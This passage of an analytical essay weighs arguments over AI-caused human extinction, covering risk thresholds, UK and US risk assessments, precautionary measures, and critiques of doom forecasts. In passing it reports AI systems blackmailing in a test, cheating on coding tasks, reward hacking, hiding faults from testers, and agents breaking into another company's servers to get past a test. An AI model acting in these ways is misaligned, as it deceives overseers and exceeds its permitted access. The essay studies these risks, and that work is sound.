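Vredenburgh objects instead that the principle gives opposite answers depending on how many decisions people consider at once. Suppose it forbids anything with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, and companies release 1,000 AI systems, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance. Each release is acceptable by itself, but together they carry a risk of about 1 in 100, which is over the limit. The principle doesn't specify whether to judge the releases individually or together. Vredenburgh doubts politicians will judge them together, because they usually think in the short term.

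This affects both of Kasirzadeh's types of risk. Each slightly more capable system adds a little to the chance of an abrupt disaster (decisive risk), and each system that a society comes to depend on makes that society a little more fragile (accumulative risk). A partial remedy for decisive risk is to limit the total and make developers share that limit, much as countries share a limit on emissions. Someone would have to estimate the risk of each release, which nobody can yet do well.

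Accumulative risk also makes it dangerous to wait for an accident to persuade people. Vredenburgh compares this risk to the build-up to a financial crisis. Banks held less and less cash but could borrow from one another when they ran short. Few failed, so there was little to prompt stricter rules until the whole system was fragile. Since the 2008 crisis, central banks have used stress tests to check how banks would cope with a sudden shock, and Vredenburgh suggests developing similar tests of how vulnerable societies are to AI. She also thinks a regulator would be wrong to keep safety rules weak in the hope that an accident would build support for a ban, since this would use the victims as a means to an end.

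### What do governments do with rare extremes?

Governments already pay to search for large asteroids, although one about three kilometres across hits the Earth only about once every ten million years, according to Willis and colleagues. The search is cheap and can show whether one will hit in the years ahead. Official lists of national risks are less likely to include very rare events.

According to an older guide to Britain's classified risk assessment, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials generally included a risk only if there was evidence that it had at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. An attack could also qualify if there was credible evidence that someone intended to carry it out and was able to, and that the country was vulnerable to it. They kept excluded risks under review.

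A 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing all 69 million people in Britain amounts to 690 expected deaths a year, so this threshold could exclude risks that matter by that measure. The rule for attacks might include a sudden strike, but only if officials already had evidence of an attacker. The assessment also scored only single events, not scenarios in which many risks happened at the same time, such as a strike that cut off power, water and communications together.

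The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of the assessment. According to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), it contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. For each one, officials plan for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after leaving out "highly unlikely extremes". This makes sense when a hospital is deciding how many beds it needs, but it excludes the part of the problem that Parfit thought most important.

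The scales also obscure differences at the extremes. The lowest likelihood band covers everything below 0.2%, over two years for deliberate attacks and five years for other events, so it includes both a risk of 1 in 600 and a risk of 1 in a million. The highest impact score is 5, for "catastrophic", so even a disaster that left no survivors would score 5.

The UK government covers artificial intelligence mostly outside the register, in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which lists it among 26 long-term challenges. The government assesses these with scenarios because it considers probabilities less useful for problems of this kind. This approach suits the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. An abrupt catastrophe caused by AI doesn't fit easily in either document, though officials consider how AI could worsen events in the register, such as cyberattacks. The government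 leaves some sensitive risks out of the public version, so a risk's absence doesn't prove that nobody is working on it.

In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires officials to assess catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. Willis and colleagues wrote their RAND study for this purpose. It covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and very large volcanic eruptions, so it doesn't screen out extreme risks as the British system does. But it doesn't rank the six by probability. The geological record suggests that one of the largest eruptions occurs about every 15,000 years, but there is no comparable record for AI. Willis and colleagues argue that putting the two on one scale would hide more than it revealed. They instead examine how each disaster could unfold, what it would do to people and their institutions,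 and how good the evidence is.

The study finds "no compelling evidence" that an AI takeover could happen within 30 years, and calls the chance over a century unknowable. This lack of evidence is a weak reason to think that a takeover can't happen, especially since the study also says that little evidence or rigorous modelling exists. A year later, RAND's own work found at least one route to extinction that it could not dismiss.

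The study also lists no ways to respond to or recover from an AI catastrophe, on the grounds that the possible routes to one are too uncertain. This seems mistaken, because people without electricity need water, food and spare transformers whether an AI, a solar storm or a foreign army caused the blackout. Britain's guide handles this better by planning for the consequences that many emergencies share, "regardless of their cause".

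### Measures that are worth it anyway

Some precautions are worth taking whatever the probability of a sudden catastrophe. A measure is worth its cost when

*B* + *p* × *k* × *L* > *C*

where *B* is its ordinary benefit, *p* the probability of the catastrophe, *k* the share of that risk which the measure removes, *L* the size of the loss and *C* the cost. If *B* is greater than *C*, nobody needs to know *p*.

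Pandemic surveillance is probably the clearest example. Britain's guide puts the chance of a catastrophic pandemic from an unknown disease at between 5% and 25% in five years. Suppose the world has a 2% chance each year of a pandemic that costs $10 trillion, and better surveillance would reduce the damage by 1%. That improvement would be worth $2 billion a year even if nobody ever engineered a disease.

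| Measure | Benefit if nobody attempts a sudden attack | Possible benefit if somebody does |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic surveillance | Earlier warning of natural outbreaks | May reveal a hidden disease before most people fall ill |
| Fewer nuclear weapons | Fewer deaths in any nuclear war | Fewer weapons for an attacker to seize |
| Limits on the strongest heat-trapping gases | Less ordinary warming | Makes secret production easier to notice |
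| Spare transformers, local power supplies and food stocks | Faster recovery from storms and accidents | Gives survivors more time to repair essential systems |
| Research on AI safety, and the ability to undo an AI system's changes | Fewer failures like the 2026 intrusions | May expose or stop an AI that is preparing an attack |

Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear weapons, restricting the gases, improving surveillance and investing in AI safety research, even to readers who doubt that AI could cause extinction. Willis and colleagues suggest several of the other measures, including small local grids and stocks of high-voltage transformers to protect against solar storms.

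None of these measures is free, and some face obstacles that the formula leaves out. A country that gives up nuclear weapons may feel less safe if its rivals keep theirs. Most of them also work best against disasters that leave survivors or give some warning. Spare transformers would help very little if the attacker were still there to destroy them.

For the most expensive proposals, above all a long halt to advanced AI, the ordinary benefits probably don't cover the cost, so people have to estimate *p*. With the invented figures above, a halt is worth its cost only if it cuts the risk of extinction by at least 0.6 percentage points. A superforecaster from the 2022 tournament who put the total risk from AI at 0.38% would have to oppose it, while a researcher who says 10% could support it even if it removed only a tenth of the risk.

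## Why are these scenarios dismissed, and which reasons hold up?

Many people reject the whole subject before estimating *p*, often without examining any particular attack, because the scenarios sound like a film, for example, or because earlier predictions of doom were wrong. The survival of isolated people, the chemistry of diamond machines and an AI's need for human labour are better reasons for doubt, but they only count against particular attacks.

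### It sounds like science fiction

In *The end is nigh*, a review for The Spectator, Ball (2025) describes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as partly "third-rate sci-fi". This is a fair complaint about the book's form, since every chapter opens with a parable and the middle of the book tells the story of Sable.

The complaint needs a further step to become an argument about the danger. Novelists and film-makers choose plots that hold an audience, and a war against machines does that better than a slow loss of political influence. People who get their idea of AI from such plots will find a war easy to imagine whether or not it is likely. Most of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought the dominant stories about AI came from science fiction rather than the state of the technology. One remarked that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence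 easy to talk about, which doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

The familiarity of the plot is not evidence for or against the scenario. H. G. Wells wrote about a time machine, which nobody has built, but he also described aircraft dropping atomic bombs in *The World Set Free* (1914). Szilard read the novel in 1932 and had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction a year later. Wells was right that such a weapon was possible but wrong about how it would behave, since his bombs go on exploding for days.

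Ball's better objection is that the book never properly explains why safeguards would inevitably fail or why a superintelligence would necessarily kill us. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, also addresses the argument itself. He reduces the book and *AI 2027* to one chain (an intelligence explosion, then superintelligence, then lethal misalignment) and examines each link. This is more useful than naming a story's genre, but El Louadi overstates what both works claim. He says they assert that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within the next decade. *AI 2027* has a second ending in which people keep control, and Yudkowsky and Soares's claim depends on somebody building superintelligence.

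### Earlier prophets were wrong

In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrongly predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Yudkowsky's early predictions are more awkward for this subject because they were about nanotechnology.

In late 1998 Yudkowsky explained on a mailing list why he wanted to build AI quickly. If nuclear war didn't come first, he wrote, "grey goo will get us a few years later". Billy Brown replied that he had never found grey goo plausible, since even a fairly specialised assembler would have more parts than a space shuttle. He expected progress in small steps, with no group ever far ahead of the rest. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), Yudkowsky called nanotechnology "the technology most likely to wipe out the human race". He wanted a self-improving AI by 2010, before nanotechnology arrived, though he allowed that both technologies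 might develop more slowly.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes another essay from the same period, in which Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and treated its deliberate misuse as virtually certain. Garfinkel lists this as a prediction of near-term extinction, but the essay gives a date only for the technology, and Yudkowsky thought superintelligence might prevent extinction. The date was still wrong, and the mailing-list remark has no such qualification.

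A later example, from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, bears on how sudden an AI catastrophe might be. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement having a few deep insights and writing an AI that could reprogram itself. Asked how big a jump he meant, he suggested that economic output could plausibly rise by a factor of 10²⁰ in not much more than a week. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating the importance of computing power and data, and AI since then has needed enormous amounts of both.

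Garfinkel admits that he deliberately picked bad predictions and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better. Yudkowsky has disowned his early writing, and he was only about twenty in 1999. Garfinkel doesn't accept youth as an excuse, because Yudkowsky helped to found an institute and spent years of his working life acting on these beliefs. One critic answered that people who break new ground end up with mixed records, and that most people with clean records never made a big claim. That is a good reason to read Yudkowsky's arguments, but it doesn't make his probabilities reliable.

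The more confident someone was in a failed prediction, the more it should count against them. Suppose somebody gives a 90% chance to each of five unrelated disasters, and none of them happens. If the 90% had been right, the chance of that would have been 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, so we should stop trusting that person's 90%. If somebody else gave each disaster a 5% chance and was right, the chance of seeing none of them would have been 77%, so the outcome is consistent with their estimate. Yudkowsky's record is therefore a good reason to discount his near-certainty. It is very weak evidence against the researchers who put the risk at 5% or 10%, most of whom made no such prediction in 1999.

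### Nothing like this has ever happened

Every prediction of human extinction that anyone has been able to check was false, because nobody would be alive to check a true one. This is an example of *observation selection*, in which the conditions needed to make an observation limit what an observer can find.

Imagine 2,000 inhabited planets. On half of them, a certain kind of disaster has a 50% chance of striking in a given period, and on the other half it has a 5% chance. Wherever it strikes, it kills everyone nine times out of ten.

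| | Riskier planets | Safer planets |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Disaster strikes | 500 | 50 |
| Disaster strikes and some people survive | 50 | 5 |
| No disaster | 500 | 950 |
| Share of planets with survivors that have a disaster in their history | 9% | 0.5% |

In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that the historical record makes the worst disasters look rarer than they are, because no one is left to count the ones that kill everyone. They called this bias the "anthropic shadow". On a riskier planet where the chance of disaster was really 50%, historians who simply counted past disasters would put it at about 9%.

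The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), arguing that the shadow doesn't bias our estimates in the way its discoverers claimed. The table, which is not his, shows why someone might agree with him. Suppose you live on a planet with no disaster in its history and don't know which kind of planet it is. Of the 1,450 such planets, 950 are safer ones, so ordinary reasoning, with no correction for the shadow, puts the chance that yours is safer at about 66%. Someone who insisted on a correction would say that survivors were bound to find that they had survived, and would compare only how common a clean history is among survivors of each kind. That would give about 52%, but it ignores that riskier planets produce fewer survivors.

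In an example from the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner finds himself alive after fifty marksmen have fired at him. He could never have found himself dead, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss. Philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, but anyone who says survival is no evidence at all has to explain why the prisoner is wrong to be suspicious.

Humanity's long survival suggests that the risk of extinction from natural disasters is low. In 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated that if natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping us out each year, our species would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years. The real yearly risk is therefore almost certainly lower than that 1 in 14,000.

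That record contains no engineered diseases or superhuman machines, so it isn't evidence that they are safe. Even nuclear weapons are too recent for it to show much. If the chance of a global nuclear war had been 1% every year since 1945, the world would still have had a 44% chance of avoiding one until now. The lack of a precedent is strong evidence that an old danger is unlikely, but weak evidence that a new one is. Since a new danger has no past cases to count, anyone arguing for it has to show how it would happen.

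### Can anyone test the claims?

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues in detail that the argument that AI will cause human extinction is untestable. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, so they have a commercial interest in continued AI development. This is a reason to check their argument carefully, but it doesn't refute it.

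The critics are asking Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory of how training shapes an AI's goals that can be tested by its predictions about today's systems, not for a hostile superintelligence. By their count, the book's main chapter on the subject has about 800 words of dialogue between fictional aliens, more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company, and effectively no research.

The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists six kinds of bad behaviour by real systems, such as blackmail in a test and cheating on programming tasks, as signs of "alien" drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that people do all these things too. They also object that when an AI behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares call this weak evidence because training produced it. By that reasoning, they say, you could suspect a colleague who brings homemade cookies to work of planning to poison everyone.

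The comparison is partly right, as a small calculation shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI system is secretly hostile. A hostile system would pass its safety tests 95% of the time, because it would behave well to gain trust, and a harmless one would pass 99% of the time. If the system passes, the chance that it is hostile falls only to 9.6%. So Yudkowsky and Soares are right that good behaviour in tests may tell us very little. But it doesn't support their theory either, and the initial 10% has to be based on something other than the tests. With the colleague, we start from long experience of colleagues, very few of whom are poisoners. Nobody has that kind of experience with highly capable AI, so a probability close to zero or close to 100% is hard to defend.

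The point about human behaviour is less reassuring than Barnett and colleagues suggest because, as a commenter on the essay observed, a *person* who became superintelligent might also be a disaster for everyone else.

Barnett and colleagues also reject the idea that people will get only one try at making AI safe. They point to the large middle ground between a harmless system and an all-powerful one. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but can't take over the world. If AI systems spend time in that middle ground, developers can find and fix problems, as OpenAI did with its language models. This expectation is reasonable, and anyone who thinks progress will be gradual should share it to some degree. But it is an extrapolation, because nobody has tested whether the method keeps working on systems that are good at hiding their faults.

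Several intermediate claims in the argument for a sudden catastrophe are open to testing now.

| Claim | Possible test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training gives AI systems goals that nobody intended | Train a system towards a known goal, then watch what it pursues in new situations | It keeps to the intended goal, even as systems become more capable |
| AI systems hide things from their testers | Compare their behaviour in obvious tests and in realistic ones | No difference |
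| They can break out of a closed environment | Let them try, with harmless targets | Containment holds through many serious attempts |
| Nobody would notice an attacker's preparations | Have a team secretly rent computers and buy harmless supplies | Banks, suppliers or police usually notice early |

The intrusions of 2026 were an unplanned version of the third test. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, as Yudkowsky argues a capable system could. But the agents were trying to get past a test, a motive that better fits the expectations of Barnett and colleagues, who had named reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) among the most plausible future risks.

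No experiment can safely settle how a system would behave once it was sure of winning. The objection that these scenarios can't be tested is therefore correct about that last step but mostly wrong about the earlier ones. It weakens the claim that extinction is nearly certain more than the claim that the danger deserves research.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big Bang, Low Bar* tries to answer, told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. Newspaper space and government time are limited, so any spent on speculation about extinction is unavailable for problems like biased hiring software or faked pornography. Some critics add that technology companies benefit when attention moves from what their products do now to what future products might do.

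Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 of them British. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much those outcomes would matter.

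The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12, though the second rise could be chance after correction for the number of tests. In every group of the third experiment, people thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

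One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the *impact* of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the same correction for multiple tests, this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment found no such effect.

These experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people stop caring about present harms. They don't measure the effects of years of coverage, or how ministers and research funders divide their money, which is where a real trade-off is most likely. The objection could still be right about those effects. Even if it is, it would affect what we should discuss and fund first, not the size of the danger.

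### What do the two sides disagree about?

Critics and believers often accuse each other of having the wrong values or ignoring the facts. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examined 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026, to find where they actually differ.

Language models did most of the analysis. They summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI, then broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. Two models did this separately and a third combined the results. The models labelled every premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement.

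This produced 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models compared each optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory. They then looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
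|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Causes and forecasts account for about two-thirds of the root disagreements, far more than their share of the premises, while facts and values are underrepresented.

The study's main example compares two computer scientists, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who appeared in separate episodes. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that engineers can add safeguards to a system as clever as a cat before anyone builds a cleverer one. He also thinks people can use good systems against any that go rogue. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He says such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a hundred years or more, and that an existential failure leaves no second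 chance.

Both men regard extinction as unacceptable. In the models' analysis, the two men's dispute comes from three questions: whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up, whether good systems could contain a disaster, and whether people's long history of finding countermeasures applies when the first failure may leave no chance to try again. All three concern whether people would have time to respond.

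Koçak and colleagues also compare the investor Marc Andreessen with Yudkowsky. Andreessen dismisses the whole argument as unfalsifiable, while Yudkowsky describes a specific moment of danger, when an AI can deceive its operators or get past their security. Koçak and colleagues observe that the two partly disagree about what counts as evidence.

The results come from models reading other models' summaries. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked them against the summaries, not the recordings, and didn't check the later comparisons between speakers. It can also be hard to tell a fact from a forecast, and guests on one podcast don't represent experts or the public. Still, Koçak and colleagues note that an earlier project also traced the dispute mainly to disagreements about forecasts and causes. In that project, opposing experts argued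 for months but barely moved closer to agreement.

### Neglect and alarm

Each side also has psychological explanations for why the other is mistaken. There is evidence for several of these explanations, and they don't all favour the same side.

*Scope insensitivity* is a weak response to the size of a harm. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88. Someone who reacts this way to human deaths will feel much the same about 800 million deaths as about eight billion.

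People also find it hard to believe in things unlike anything they have seen. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) say people struggle to take extinction seriously because they avoid thinking about death, can't connect the story to their own lives, and underestimate repeated doubling. They work for campaigning and policy groups, and they say the public worries more about AI when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. That is useful to campaigners, but a message's persuasiveness doesn't show how large the danger is.

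Other habits of thought lead people to exaggerate risks. A vivid danger seems more likely than a dull one, and a detailed story adds to this effect because people often judge a specific scenario more likely than a general one that includes it (the conjunction fallacy). After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths over the following year.

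Group loyalty can make people more or less pessimistic about AI. Garfinkel noticed that an essay in which Yudkowsky all but gave up hope drew a strong reaction from people who worry about AI, though it contained no significant new arguments. He thinks many of them were deferring to someone they admired, and that newcomers are particularly likely to do so. Among the podcast guests, speakers from industry were less likely to be pessimistic, perhaps because they know the technology better or because they find it hard to think badly of their own work.

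Any of these explanations could be true of a particular person, but none of them shows whether that person is right. Even if Yudkowsky's readers defer to him too much, or Mechanize's founders have too much money at stake, whether these scenarios are possible depends on practical questions, such as whether an attacker could reach people on the most remote islands and whether a self-copying machine could work outdoors.
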